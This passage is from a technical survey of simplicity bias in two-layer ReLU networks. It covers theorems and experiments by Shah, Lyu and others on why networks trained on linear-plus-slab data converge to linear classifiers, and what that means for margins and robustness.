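The theorem stops just before that point, at the last whole step at which every example is still below margin 1. (With step size 1 this is the third step, where the linear weight is 1.5/√m. The theorem's 2/√m ignores the rounding to whole steps.) The theorem doesn't cover the short final phase in which only some examples have passed margin 1. The examples still below it might include more of one slab value than the other, so the cancellation could be slightly off. The imbalance is probably small, because the noise weights affect the margins more than the slab weights do.

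### How the proof works

The proof is an induction over the steps. It uses one error term,

Eₜ = 2·(1 + η/4)^t / (√(dm)·ln d)

and shows that if the following statements hold after t steps, they also hold after t + 1:

- every example in the batch has output margin at most 1
- w₁ equals tηa/2, up to an error of Eₜ
- |w₂| is at most Eₜ
- σ is at most √d·Eₜ

The first statement removes the loss from the problem, because the steepness is then 1 everywhere. The remaining step is to estimate how far each part of the gradient is from its average over the data distribution. Each batch is new, so its examples are independent of the current weights and standard concentration bounds apply.

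Shah and colleagues bound the sampling error in the linear and slab coordinates using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many independent, bounded terms can be from its mean. The error is at most (5|a|/d)·√(ln(Cd²)/C). In 2,500 dimensions with C = 1, this is 0.008 times the output weight, or twice the slab push. The bound is too loose to measure the slab push, but the proof only needs to show that the push is small.

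The noise coordinates need more care because there are so many of them. The proof splits their gradient into a part along the neuron's current noise weights and a part perpendicular to them. Along the noise weights, the contributions of positive and negative examples nearly cancel. The gate does not depend on the perpendicular part of the noise, so the perpendicular part of the gradient is an average of independent normal vectors. With n examples in the batch, its length is about |a|·√(d/(2n)). That would be about 0.7|a| if n were d, which is more than the linear push, but with n = d² it is about 0.014|a| in 2,500 dimensions. This is the main reason the theorem needs so many examples.

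Few steps are enough because each step is large. The error term grows by a factor of at most 1 + η/4 per step, and the margin gets close to 1 within 4/η steps, so the error grows by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.72 over that time. If the run were much longer, the same induction would no longer give a useful bound on the slab weight.

The predictions follow from these statements about the weights. After the first step, the linear part of w·x is tηay/2, which is much larger than the noise part in high dimensions. So neurons with positive output weight are active on the positive examples, the others are active on the negative ones, and y·f(x) is close to tη/4. The same calculation applies to a test example. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Shah and colleagues found the extension to test examples unclear, because the relevant lemma appeared to cover only the training loss, but didn't expect the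 problem to affect the theorem.

A different step does need a correction. One lemma bounds the slab's effect on the gates by assuming that w₁ is already well away from zero, which isn't true before the first step. As the table shows, the first step moves a typical slab weight by about 0.2η/√(dm), which is larger than the theorem's bound by a factor of order ln d. The main conclusion still holds, because the linear weight ends near 2/√m, about 10√d/η times the size of that movement (500 times in the example).

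### How far the theorem reaches

The proof only works in extremely high dimensions, d ≥ exp((8c/η)²), where η is the step size and c is a constant of the proof. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of the paper by Shah and colleagues called this an "extremely strong" assumption and complained that the main text did not mention it. Setting c to 10 and the step size to an "unrealistically large" 1 gives d > e^6400, a number with about 2,780 digits. In the published version c is above 14, and even a step size of 4, at which one step would bring the margin to 1, requires d > e^800.

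The published theorem does include the condition, but as a minimum step size. For d = 2,500, this minimum is above 40, ten times what a single step can use. So strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to any dataset of realistic size. But the gradient formulas hold in any dimension, so they are better evidence than the theorem for what happens at d = 2,500.

The meta-reviewer also pointed out that the theorem does not cover two dimensions. This gap matters because the proof relies on the noise coordinates to determine the gates at the start, which makes the slab values nearly cancel. Without noise, half of all random neurons have |w₂| > |w₁| and are active on exactly one of the two positive inputs. For those neurons, the slab coordinate gets on average half the push of the linear coordinate, instead of 1/125 of it.

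#### A narrower linear cue

In LSN, the linear cue also has the wider gap. Its two classes are 2 apart, while neighbouring slabs are 1 apart. Shah and colleagues add that their claim holds even if the linear margin is much smaller than the slab margin, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover that case.

In the small-step calculation, if x₁ is ±γ instead of ±1, the linear weight grows more slowly and has less influence on the gates. The slab weight then has longer to grow, and for a neuron with positive output weight, its growth factor is e^(1/(2γ²)) instead of e^½. A typical slab weight starts at σ/√d, so it must grow by a factor of √d to become as large as the noise and start controlling the gates. The growth factor reaches √d when γ is below about 1/√(ln d).

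For d = 2,500, the threshold for γ is 0.36. At γ = 0.1, the network's reliance on the slab would stay small only if d were above e^100, or about 10^43. The claim is therefore right for any fixed γ as d goes to infinity, but in ordinary dimensions the network should also rely on the slab when the linear cue is narrow. This agrees with the early-alignment calculation in the plane, where most neurons with positive output weight turned towards the slab at γ = 0.1.

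#### Balanced point masses

Both cues in LSN take exact values, and the two positive slab values are equally likely, which matters more. Suppose that x₂ is +1 for three quarters of the positive examples and −1 for the rest. The slab coordinate is then correlated with the label, and its initial push is a/8, a quarter of the linear push, whatever the dimension. Once the gates have settled, neurons with positive output weight receive half as much push on the slab coordinate as on the linear one. But w₂ would move in the same direction in all of these neurons, so the network would use x₂ as a weak linear cue without learning that both +1 and −1 indicate a positive label.

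#### Fixed output weights and no biases

The output weights are fixed and equal in size, so no neuron can gain more influence than the others by growing its output weight. If both layers were trained, as in the early-alignment analysis, a small group of neurons that happened to point along the slab could outgrow the rest and affect the output more than they do here.

The missing biases matter less here than in the three-point opening example, because the network can use the noise coordinates in LSN instead. In high dimensions, the average of |x₃|, …, |x_d| is nearly the same for every input, so it can replace the constant in the bent boundary 2x₁ + |x₂| = ½. This takes two neurons per noise coordinate, which the stated width condition allows. A bias-free network can therefore represent a boundary with a larger input margin, but gradient descent does not find it.

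#### Other data and longer training

The theorem covers a single data distribution. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that Shah and colleagues phrased their claims as if they applied to neural networks in general, and Morwani and colleagues later described the datasets behind such results as "very specialized". Pellegrini and Biroli also proved in 2020 that training a very wide two-layer ReLU network on infinite data with the hinge loss leads to a linear classifier. Lyu and colleagues point out that this proof requires the input distribution to depend only on distance from the origin. This rules out slab cues like the one in LSN.

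The theorem also doesn't cover the limit of long training. With the hinge loss this hardly matters, because training ends soon after the period the theorem covers. With the logistic loss training continues, but judging by the gradient, the network would probably still not start using the slab on LSN. Suppose the neurons with positive output weight together favoured the slab value +1. Positive examples with that value would then have larger output margins than those with −1, and the loss would be less steep at them, so the next updates would push the slab weights back. As long as the gates stay the same, training with the logistic loss corrects any preference between the two slab values and never builds up a preference for both over 0.

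That argument is not a proof, and it depends on the gates that the first steps set up. Lyu and colleagues proved convergence to a linear classifier when both layers train with the logistic loss, but only for leaky ReLU neurons and symmetric datasets. LSN is not symmetric, since a negative input always has slab value 0. Whether the network with the largest normalized margin uses the slab is a separate question, which Morwani and colleagues answered in 2023 for a much broader family of data.

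## 2020: Experiments with one linear cue and many slab cues

The theorem requires an enormous number of dimensions and covers only one slab cue. Shah and colleagues also trained networks of ordinary size on data with dozens of predictive slab cues, and these networks still used only the linear cue.

### Fifty coordinates that each determine the label

The main dataset, LMS-k (linear and multiple slabs), has one linear coordinate and d − 1 independent k-slab coordinates, where k is 5 or 7. Every coordinate fully predicts the label. A variant called MS-(5,7) has one 5-slab coordinate and many 7-slab coordinates, with no linear cue. By default, d is 50.

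All coordinates run from −1 to 1. The gap between neighbouring intervals of opposite classes is 0.2 for both linear and slab cues, so the linear cue lacks the wider gap it has in LSN. Its advantage here is its correlation with the label. The product of label and coordinate averages 0.55 for the linear cue and 0 for a slab cue. Shah and colleagues also chose the slab probabilities so that both classes have the same variance on each slab coordinate, which means the average of x² doesn't separate the classes either. The classes first differ in the average of x⁴, by about 0.11 for a 5-slab cue and 0.03 for a 7-slab cue.

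As a result, the slabs have very little influence on the first gradient. For a bias-free neuron with random starting weights, the average push on the linear coordinate of LMS-5 is 0.275 times the output weight, while a typical slab coordinate gets about 0.0003. With 50,000 training examples, the sampling error of the slab push is about 0.0014, which is larger than the push itself. The linear push is about 900 times the slab push, compared with 18 times for LSN in 50 dimensions. The experiments on LMS are therefore weak evidence about 3-slab cues like the one in LSN, which start with a much stronger gradient.

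### Shuffling one cue at a time

Shah and colleagues test which cues a trained network uses by replacing the values of one coordinate, or a group of coordinates, in each test example with those of another random example. The coordinates keep their usual distribution but lose their connection to the label. The authors then measure the network's accuracy, the distribution of its outputs, and the AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve. The AUC is 1 if every positive example gets a higher output than every negative one, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random and the classes are equally large.

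If shuffling a cue lowers the AUC to 0.5, and shuffling all the others changes nothing, the network relies on that cue alone. Accuracy would not be enough to establish this. In the opening example, with the bent boundary 2x₁ + |x₂| = ½, shuffling x₁ lowers accuracy to 50% because the sign of x₁ decides every prediction. This drop would wrongly suggest that the classifier ignores x₂. The AUC stays at about 0.8, because among inputs with the same x₁, the positive ones still get higher outputs.

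The results for two-layer networks were as clear as they could be:

| Data | Neurons | Number of more complex cues | AUC with the simplest cue shuffled | AUC with all other cues shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | 100 | 49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| LMS-5 | 2,000 | 49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| LMS-5 | 2,000 | 249 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| LMS-7 | 100 | 1 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | 2,000 | 49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | 2,000 | 249 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

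Shuffling all the slabs did not even bring the outputs for positive and negative examples closer together. If a network had used the slabs to become more confident in a decision based on the linear cue, shuffling them would have changed its outputs. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear cue reached 100% accuracy from the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

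The fourth row has only two dimensions, a case the theorem does not cover. The network ignored the slab cue here too, but the 7-slab cue is harder to learn than the theorem's 3-slab cue.

In MS-(5,7) neither kind of cue is linear, so a preference for straight boundaries can't explain the last two rows. The number of pieces can explain them, and so can the early gradient, because the average of x⁴ differs between the two classes about four times as much on the 5-slab coordinate as on a 7-slab coordinate. These data don't separate the two explanations, because the cue with fewer pieces also has the stronger early gradient.

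Shah and colleagues found that two-layer networks trained on LMS-7 still relied on the linear cue alone when the starting weights ranged from a tenth to ten times the usual size, and when training included dropout or stronger weight decay. Replacing SGD with Adam also made no difference in networks with two hidden layers, although Vasudeva and colleagues later found that, on their Gaussian data, networks trained with Adam do use the nonlinear cue.

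The only change that had a clear effect was starting from a network that already used the slabs. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on slabs alone, mixed its weights with random ones in varying proportions, and continued training on data with a linear cue. The final network used only the linear cue if at least half of the mixture was random, and otherwise kept some of its reliance on the slabs. Even the unmixed network, which classified everything correctly at the start, came to use the linear cue as well. They suggest this happened because its training loss was not yet zero.

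All of these runs were finite, so they don't rule out that a network would start using the slabs much later. On the synthetic data, training stopped once the loss fell below 0.01 or after 500 passes over the data. With the logistic loss, 0.01 corresponds to an output margin of about 4.6 on a typical example.

The scale of the cues was also the same throughout. The linear cue in LMS has a narrow gap, but most of its values are far from zero, and their average drives the early gradient. A cue that is always ±0.1 has the same gap but produces less than a fifth of that gradient. In the earlier calculations, such a cue lost to the slab in the plane. The LMS experiments show that a small margin alone doesn't make a network stop using the linear cue, but they don't test a cue like this, so they don't show that the linear cue wins at every scale.

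The experiments used cues with few slabs because slab cues resemble periodic functions, which gradient methods fail to learn when they have many periods. SGD learns cues with 5 or 7 slabs quickly.

### A linear cue that is wrong 5% of the time

A network that ignores the slabs in LMS-5 loses no accuracy, since the linear cue is enough to predict the label. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear cue less accurate. In the noisy version of LMS-7, the linear coordinate of 10% of the examples lies in the uninformative range around zero. This limits the linear cue to 95% accuracy, while each of the 49 slab cues still allows 100%.

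The training set had 40,000 examples, enough for networks to reach about 100% test accuracy from the slabs when the linear cue was absent. For each network size, the authors tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. Any combination that led the network to learn a slab properly would have beaten 95% and won this selection. None did:

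| Accuracy | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 300 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 98.4% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Test data | 94.0% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Test data, all slabs shuffled | 94.1% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Test data, linear cue shuffled | 49.8% | 49.8% | 49.7% |

About 4,000 training examples lie in the uninformative range, and the linear rule gets about half of them wrong. The network with 200 neurons misclassifies only 80 training examples, so it must have fitted some 1,900 exceptions to that rule in another way. Its test accuracy in the same range is about 49%, no better than guessing. A slab rule would also have worked on new examples there, so the network did not use one to fit the exceptions.

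The network must therefore have memorized those examples, using whatever combination of coordinates distinguished each one from its neighbours. Two other observations fit this explanation. Weight decay above 0.0005 lowered training accuracy to 95% and left test accuracy at 95%, so it removed the memorization without making the network learn a slab. The smallest network, which has the least capacity, also fitted the fewest exceptions.

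Similar memorization occurs in much larger networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied a 50-layer network that classifies birds in photos whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird. Removing up to three of its channels changed accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on training photos with the "wrong" background, but by at most about 2 points on other training photos. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable. The two-layer networks may also have stored their exceptions in a few neurons.

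It is harder to explain why the networks memorized examples instead of learning a slab. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proposed that when two cues are equally easy to learn, training favours the solution that memorizes the fewest examples. On noisy LMS-7 that would be a slab rule, which leaves nothing to memorize. But the slabs here are much harder to learn than the linear cue, and this evidently outweighed the need to memorize 1,900 exceptions.

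With more data, networks might switch from a simple cue to a more predictive complex one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data, which consists of the rule plus the labels that the rule fails to predict. A complex rule adds a fixed length to this description, while an imperfect simple rule adds more as the dataset grows, because it leaves more labels to list. On images of coloured digits, networks switched from colour to the more predictive shape as the training set grew, and they switched sooner when colour was noisier. The dataset sizes at which they switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes across all configurations.

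In these terms, the noisy linear cue leaves 1 bit unexplained for one example in ten, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 examples. A slab rule would shorten the total description only if describing it took less than 4,000 bits more than describing the linear rule. Marty and colleagues measure the length of a rule's description by how much data a network needs to learn the rule. If the network makes no progress on the slabs in its first 4,000 examples, the slab rule's description is already about 4,000 bits long. The 95% result may therefore hold only up to some larger number of examples, though nobody seems to have tested this on noisy LMS-7.

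### How much robustness the slabs would add

In LMS-5, relying on the linear cue alone makes the network easy to fool. A classifier could score each coordinate by its distance from the nearest boundary point on that coordinate, positive on the positive side and negative on the negative side, and predict the label from the sum of the d scores.

Every gap is 0.2 wide, so each score has the correct sign and a size of at least 0.1. The sum is therefore at least 0.1·d in the correct direction. Adding a vector δ to the input changes the sum by at most

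|δ₁| + … + |δ_d| ≤ √d · ‖δ‖

so flipping the prediction takes a perturbation of length at least 0.1·√d. In 50 dimensions this is 0.71. No classifier can guarantee more, because two inputs with opposite labels can be as close as 0.2·√d.

A classifier that uses only the linear cue has an input margin of 0.1, a seventh as much. As d grows, its margin stays constant while the best possible margin grows like √d. The more robust classifier needs only about 150 neurons with biases, so a network with 2,000 neurons could easily represent it.

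Shah and colleagues checked where trained networks are vulnerable by computing universal perturbations, which are single vectors that ruin a network's accuracy when added to every input. For LMS-5, 99.6% of the perturbation fell on the linear cue, and for MS-(5,7), 99.9% fell on the 5-slab cue. A fixed shift along a linear cue can push only one of the two classes across the boundary, so it can reduce accuracy to 50% but not to zero. Perturbations computed for one network also worked on others, as expected if they all rely on the same cue.

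Shah and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation for why image classifiers are so sensitive to small perturbations. One NeurIPS reviewer considered most of that discussion speculation, and another called the step from these datasets to others "a large leap of faith". The calculation above supports their caution, because the √d advantage requires many independent cues that each determine the label, and the paper doesn't show that natural images have them.

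### Ensembles and adversarial training

Averaging several networks helps only if their errors differ. Shah and colleagues raised the noise in the linear cue to 50%, which limits its accuracy to 75%. Ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks all stayed at 75%, because every member had learned the same linear rule. On data with only 5-slab cues, independently trained networks relied on different coordinates, and ensembles of 5 and 10 improved test accuracy by about 15% and 20%. Ensembles can therefore combine equally simple cues, but they don't recover a cue that no member uses.

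Adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs perturbed to cause mistakes, had a similar limit. Shah and colleagues tested it on 20-dimensional data with ten 5-slab cues and ten 7-slab cues, where the 7-slabs had the wider gaps. The best classifier withstands perturbations up to length 0.62, but one that uses only the 5-slabs withstands at most 0.30. Networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons became fully robust up to 0.25, using the 5-slabs alone. When the training perturbations reached 0.30, the networks would have needed the 7-slabs, but training failed and accuracy fell to 50%. Doubling the width did not help. Adversarial training thus made the networks use several simple cues together, but never a complex one. These data had no linear cue, however, so the experiment doesn't directly test the competition in LMS.

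Shah and colleagues found the same exclusive reliance in deep convolutional networks, which used only the digit when trained on images that join a handwritten digit to a photo of a car or truck. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) repeated the experiment with a four-layer fully connected network. This network began to rely on the photo only after repeated rounds of training that blocked the main weight directions from earlier rounds.

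## 2021: Symmetric data and convergence to a linear classifier

Shah and colleagues stopped every run after a finite time, so their networks might have started to use a slab cue later. Lyu and colleagues ruled this out for one class of data. They followed training from small starting weights to the limit of infinite time and proved that the network ends as a linear classifier. Their setting is as follows:

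- The network is a bias-free leaky ReLU network with at least two neurons, and both layers train.
- Training is gradient flow on the logistic loss.
- The hidden weights start as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. The output weights start the same way, with a standard deviation proportional to σ.
- Some straight boundary through the origin separates the classes.
- The dataset is symmetric, so it contains −x with the opposite label whenever it contains x.

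### Homogeneity and KKT points

A network is L-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive constant c multiplies its output by c^L. Bias-free two-layer networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU neurons are 2-homogeneous, so their normalized margin depends only on the direction of θ, the vector of all the weights.

Maximizing the normalized margin is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every example an output margin of at least 1:

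minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to qᵢ(θ) ≥ 1 for every example i

A KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution of such a problem. In this case θ must meet all the constraints, and there must be numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 with

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ ∇qᵢ(θ)

where λᵢ is zero unless qᵢ is exactly 1. For a single neuron, the condition reads

wₖ = aₖ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ φ′(wₖ·xᵢ) xᵢ and aₖ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ φ(wₖ·xᵢ)

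so the examples with the smallest output margin determine every neuron's weights. It also follows that |aₖ| = ‖wₖ‖.

The earlier theory of late training guarantees that once the average loss on n examples falls below ln(2)/n, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of the margin-maximization problem. A linear classifier therefore converges to the maximum-margin solution, because its problem is convex and that solution is the only KKT point. The problem isn't convex for a network with a hidden layer, and a KKT point can be far from the maximum-margin solution.

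A simple case is a network in which only one leaky ReLU neuron has nonzero weights. Let w\* be the unit vector of the linear classifier with the largest input margin, ρ. With hidden weights proportional to w\* and a positive output weight, the neuron classifies symmetric data correctly, but its outputs on negative examples are smaller by the factor α. This network satisfies every KKT condition with a normalized margin of αρ/2. Adding a second neuron pointing the opposite way would raise the margin to (1 + α)ρ/4. For α = 0.1, that is an increase from 0.05ρ to 0.275ρ.

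The boundary in this case is still straight, but Lyu and colleagues also show a symmetric, linearly separable dataset on which a network with a bent boundary satisfies the KKT conditions. The theory of late training therefore can't rule out a nonlinear solution. Some earlier results reached the largest normalized margin, but under strong conditions. Ji and Telgarsky needed a number of neurons exponential in the input dimension, and Phuong and Lampert needed data in which every training point, used as a weight vector, classifies all the others correctly.

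### The network with the largest margin is linear

The first main theorem is that every bias-free leaky ReLU network with the largest possible normalized margin on linearly separable, symmetric data computes a linear function. This result does not involve training.

A short proof uses a decomposition from Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (A 2024 workshop version has the title *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?*) The leaky ReLU is the sum of a linear function and a multiple of the absolute value:

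φ(z) = (1 + α)/2 · z + (1 − α)/2 · |z|

Applying this to every neuron splits the network into two parts:

f(x) = v·x + e(x)

v = (1 + α)/2 · Σₖ aₖwₖ and e(x) = (1 − α)/2 · Σₖ aₖ|wₖ·x|

The second part is even, meaning that e(−x) = e(x). So a bias-free two-layer network of any width is a linear function plus an even one.

Now take a positive example x and its mirror image −x, which is negative. Their output margins are

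v·x + e(x) and v·x − e(x)

The two margins average v·x, and the smaller is v·x − |e(x)|. The even part adds as much to one example's margin as it subtracts from the other's, so it can never raise the smallest output margin in the dataset.

The even part might still be worthwhile if it allowed smaller weights. It doesn't, because for any network

‖v‖ ≤ (1 + α)/2 · Σₖ |aₖ|‖wₖ‖ ≤ (1 + α)/4 · Σₖ (aₖ² + ‖wₖ‖²)

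The smallest output margin is at most ‖v‖ρ, because no linear classifier has an input margin larger than ρ. Dividing by the sum of squared weights shows that no network has a normalized margin above (1 + α)ρ/4.

A network reaches this bound only if every inequality holds with equality. All the vectors aₖwₖ must then point along w\*, with |aₖ| = ‖wₖ‖, so wₖ = aₖw\*. The even part becomes a constant times |w\*·x|, and it must vanish on the examples closest to the boundary. The constant is therefore zero, and f is linear. Two neurons with opposite weights are enough to reach the bound. Lyu and colleagues prove the theorem in a similar way, by comparing any network with a two-neuron linear one.

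### Three phases of training

The second main theorem shows that gradient flow finds this maximum. For a network with m neurons, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) over the random starting weights, there is a threshold for σ below which the direction of the weights always converges. The limit, with the weights scaled to total length 1, is

f(x) = (1 + α)/4 · w\*·x

The theorem needs two regularity conditions. The average of yx over the data, called μ, must not be perpendicular to any input. A tiny change to the data can ensure this. Gradient flow must also follow a unique path from certain starting points, which isn't guaranteed because the leaky ReLU has a kink.

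**Alignment with μ.** While the weights are small, each neuron follows the G-function. On symmetric data the absolute values in it cancel between x and −x, which leaves

G(w) = (1 + α)/4 · w·μ

(The published formula has (1 + α)/2 here, which changes only the speed.) The gates have dropped out. Whichever way a neuron points, it is active on one example of each mirrored pair and inactive on the other, and both examples push it in the same direction. With κ = (1 + α)‖μ‖/4 and μ̄ the unit vector along μ, the motion of a neuron is

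dwₖ/dt = κaₖμ̄ and daₖ/dt = κwₖ·μ̄

The sum wₖ·μ̄ + aₖ grows like e^(κt), while the difference wₖ·μ̄ − aₖ shrinks at the same rate. The part of wₖ perpendicular to μ̄ does not change, so it becomes negligible in comparison. Every neuron ends up with hidden weights close to bₖμ̄ and output weight close to bₖ, for some number bₖ. This number has the same sign as the initial value of wₖ·μ̄ + aₖ, so an output weight can change sign in this phase.

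**Reduction to two neurons.** The network now has one group of neurons pointing along μ̄, with positive output weights, and another along −μ̄, with negative ones. Neurons that point in exactly the same direction, with output weights in proportion to their lengths, keep those proportions under gradient flow. Each group then acts like one neuron whose squared length is the sum of the squared lengths in the group. The real network's neurons are only approximately aligned, but Lyu and colleagues show that the network follows the two-neuron path as closely as desired over any fixed time interval if σ is small enough.

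The probability in the theorem comes from this step. Each bₖ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all m have the same sign with probability 2 · 2^(−m) = 2^(−(m−1)), which is 50% for two neurons and 0.2% for ten. When all the signs match, the network effectively has one neuron and can't reach the largest normalized margin. The boundary would probably still be the same straight line, because the single-neuron KKT point also lies along w\*.

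A two-neuron network that starts with one neuron on each side of the boundary of w\* converges to the maximum-margin direction. The neurons may differ in strength at first, which gives the network an even part. If the positive neuron is stronger, positive examples have larger output margins than negative ones. The loss is then steeper on the negative examples, so the negative neuron catches up.

The two-neuron approximation holds up to a fixed time as σ goes to zero, but the theorem fixes σ and lets time go to infinity. Lyu and colleagues close this gap with a result for any homogeneous network trained with the logistic loss. If the weights are large enough and their direction is close enough to a local maximum of the normalized margin, the direction stays nearby under gradient flow and converges to one with the same margin as that maximum. They use the two-neuron approximation until the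 real network meets these conditions, and the local result covers the rest of training.

The proof gives no value for the threshold on σ, which can depend on the random draw, and no bound on the training time. This makes it hard to tell whether a given experiment satisfies the theorem.

### A 4-slab cue that leads at first

The theorem doesn't require the linear cue to have the stronger gradient. Consider a dataset of four points:

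| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| (0.1, 1) | +1 |
| (−0.1, ⅓) | −1 |
| (0.1, −⅓) | +1 |
| (−0.1, −1) | −1 |

The first coordinate is a linear cue with a gap of 0.1 on each side. The second is a 4-slab cue, with boundary points at −⅔, 0 and ⅔. Either cue alone is enough to classify all four points, and the dataset is symmetric.

The average of yx is μ = (0.1, ⅓), which lies only 17 degrees from the slab axis. After alignment the network relies mostly on x₂ but uses it as a linear cue, with larger values counting as more positive. It classifies (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1) correctly and the other two points incorrectly.

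The best straight boundary is x₁ = 0, because tilting it in either direction brings one pair of points closer to it. So w\* is (1, 0), ρ is 0.1, and by the theorem the network must eventually lose its tilt towards the slab axis.

If the two groups of neurons are equally strong, the whole path is easy to compute. The network then computes v·x, and apart from the time scale, v follows

dv/dt = ‖v‖ · [ g + (g·v̂)v̂ ]

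where g is the average of s(q)·yx and v̂ is the unit vector along v. The first term comes from the hidden weights and the second from the output weights. Starting from almost zero, numerical integration gives approximately these values:

| Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Loss | Accuracy | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 50% | – |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 50% | – |
| 4.4 | 1.3 | 0.42 | about to reach 100% | 0 |
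| 27 | 0.9 | 0.057 | 100% | 0.089 |
| 275 | 0.8 | 10⁻¹² | 100% | 0.099 |

The weight on x₂ stops growing once the gradients from the misclassified points cancel those from the correctly classified ones. After that, the gradients from all four points still increase the weight on x₁, which grows until it determines every prediction. The weight on x₂ settles near 0.82, so its share of the total shrinks towards zero. This happens very slowly, as the input margin reaches 0.099 only when the loss is about 10⁻¹². In practice, training would stop well before the limit, with the boundary still slightly tilted.

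The early phase therefore doesn't determine the final classifier here. Alignment favours the slab coordinate by more than three to one, but the final classifier doesn't depend on it.

### What the missing biases explain

A bent boundary can be much farther from these four points. One of the best is the set where

0.3x₁ + z(x₂) = 0, with z(x₂) = x₂ + ⅔ − 2·ReLU(x₂ + ⅓) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − ⅓)

The function z zigzags, and its sign alone gives every label. The boundary where z changes sign is 0.348 from each point. This is the largest possible margin, because the nearest points with opposite labels are 0.696 apart. Four ReLU neurons with biases can represent this boundary.

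The difference between 0.348 and 0.1 comes from the network in the theorem having no biases, not from training. A function is odd if f(−x) = −f(x). Zhang and colleagues point out that the only odd functions a bias-free two-layer network can represent are linear, because such a network is a linear function plus an even one. The bent function above is odd but not linear, so no bias-free two-layer network can compute it, however many neurons it has.

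The network might still represent a different nonlinear function with a larger input margin, but the same decomposition excludes that too. Suppose a bias-free two-layer network has input margin r on symmetric data. Take a positive example x and any point u within distance r of it. The network must output a positive value at u. It must output a negative one at −u, which lies within distance r of the negative example −x. Therefore

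v·u + e(u) > 0 and −v·u + e(u) < 0

Together these give v·u > |e(u)|, so the linear classifier v also labels u correctly. This holds for every such point, so v has an input margin of at least r. Therefore, on symmetric data, no bias-free two-layer network has a larger input margin than the best linear classifier.

So in the four-point example, gradient flow finds the boundary with the largest input margin that the network can represent, and the loss of robustness comes entirely from the missing biases. The theorem shows that training avoids nonlinear KKT points with worse normalized margins, but it provides no evidence that a network able to represent the better bent boundary would learn the straight one. The experiments of Shah and colleagues, and their theorem on data with noise coordinates, are more informative on that question because a better nonlinear boundary was available there.

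More layers would not help with these four points. Zhang and colleagues give an odd, nonlinear function that a bias-free network with two hidden layers can represent:

g(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(−x₂))

But in a bias-free network of any depth, doubling the input doubles the output, so in the plane its decision boundary consists of rays from the origin. One ray must pass between (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, ⅓), and no such ray is more than 0.1 away from both points.

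#### The same path as a linear network

Zhang and colleagues also compare training with that of a two-layer linear network. They assume that the neurons have already aligned along a single line and that the two groups are equally strong. These assumptions become accurate for a wide network with small starting weights. On symmetric data, the ReLU or leaky ReLU network then learns exactly the same sequence of functions as the linear network, but (1 + α)/2 times as fast and with weights √(2/(1 + α)) times as large. For the ordinary ReLU (α = 0), training takes twice as long and the weights are 1.41 times as large.

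Small random starting weights satisfy the assumption only approximately, but in simulations that used them, the weights of the two networks differed by less than 0.3% after this rescaling. The equivalence also holds for the squared loss, where both networks converge to the ordinary least squares solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard convergence to the maximum-margin classifier as a property of linear networks, which ReLU networks share when the data make them behave like linear ones. On this view, the convergence does not depend on leaky neurons, although the full proof from random starting weights by Lyu and colleagues covers only leaky networks.

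The equivalence needs only a symmetric input distribution and an odd label function, so it holds even when the data are not linearly separable. If x₁ is removed from the four-point example, the labels are still an odd function of x₂. A network with biases could classify all four points using x₂, but a bias-free network gets only half of them right, even with no linear cue competing with the slab.

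Biases would remove this restriction, but the theorem would no longer apply. The constant input that represents a bias has the same sign for x and −x, so the extended dataset isn't symmetric and the gates no longer cancel. Biases don't necessarily make training less linear, however. *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* reports experiments in the rich regime in which ReLU networks with biases had learning dynamics strongly aligned with those of linear models. A lack of capacity can't explain this alignment, since a wide ReLU network with biases can represent the nonlinear solutions. But similar dynamics don't prove that the final classifier is linear when a slab cue is also present.

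### Slab cues with an odd number of slabs

The 4-slab cue fits the theorem because its label changes when x₂ changes sign. With an odd number of slabs arranged symmetrically around zero, as in the experiments, x₂ and −x₂ belong to the same class.

An odd-slab cue can't be fully predictive on the symmetric data that the theorem assumes. If a dataset contains x and −x with opposite labels, the cue assigns the same label to both and gets one wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the opening example, the LSN data or any of the 5-slab and 7-slab data of Shah and colleagues.

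Lyu and colleagues mention that data augmentation can create the symmetry, by adding (−x, −y) to the training set for every example (x, y). They propose this for cases where a linear classifier is known to have produced the labels. If the data also contain a nonlinear cue, the augmentation can destroy it. In the opening example it adds these points:

| Original example | Added example |
|---|---|
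| (−1, 0), negative | (1, 0), positive |
| (1, 1), positive | (−1, −1), negative |
| (1, −1), positive | (−1, 1), negative |

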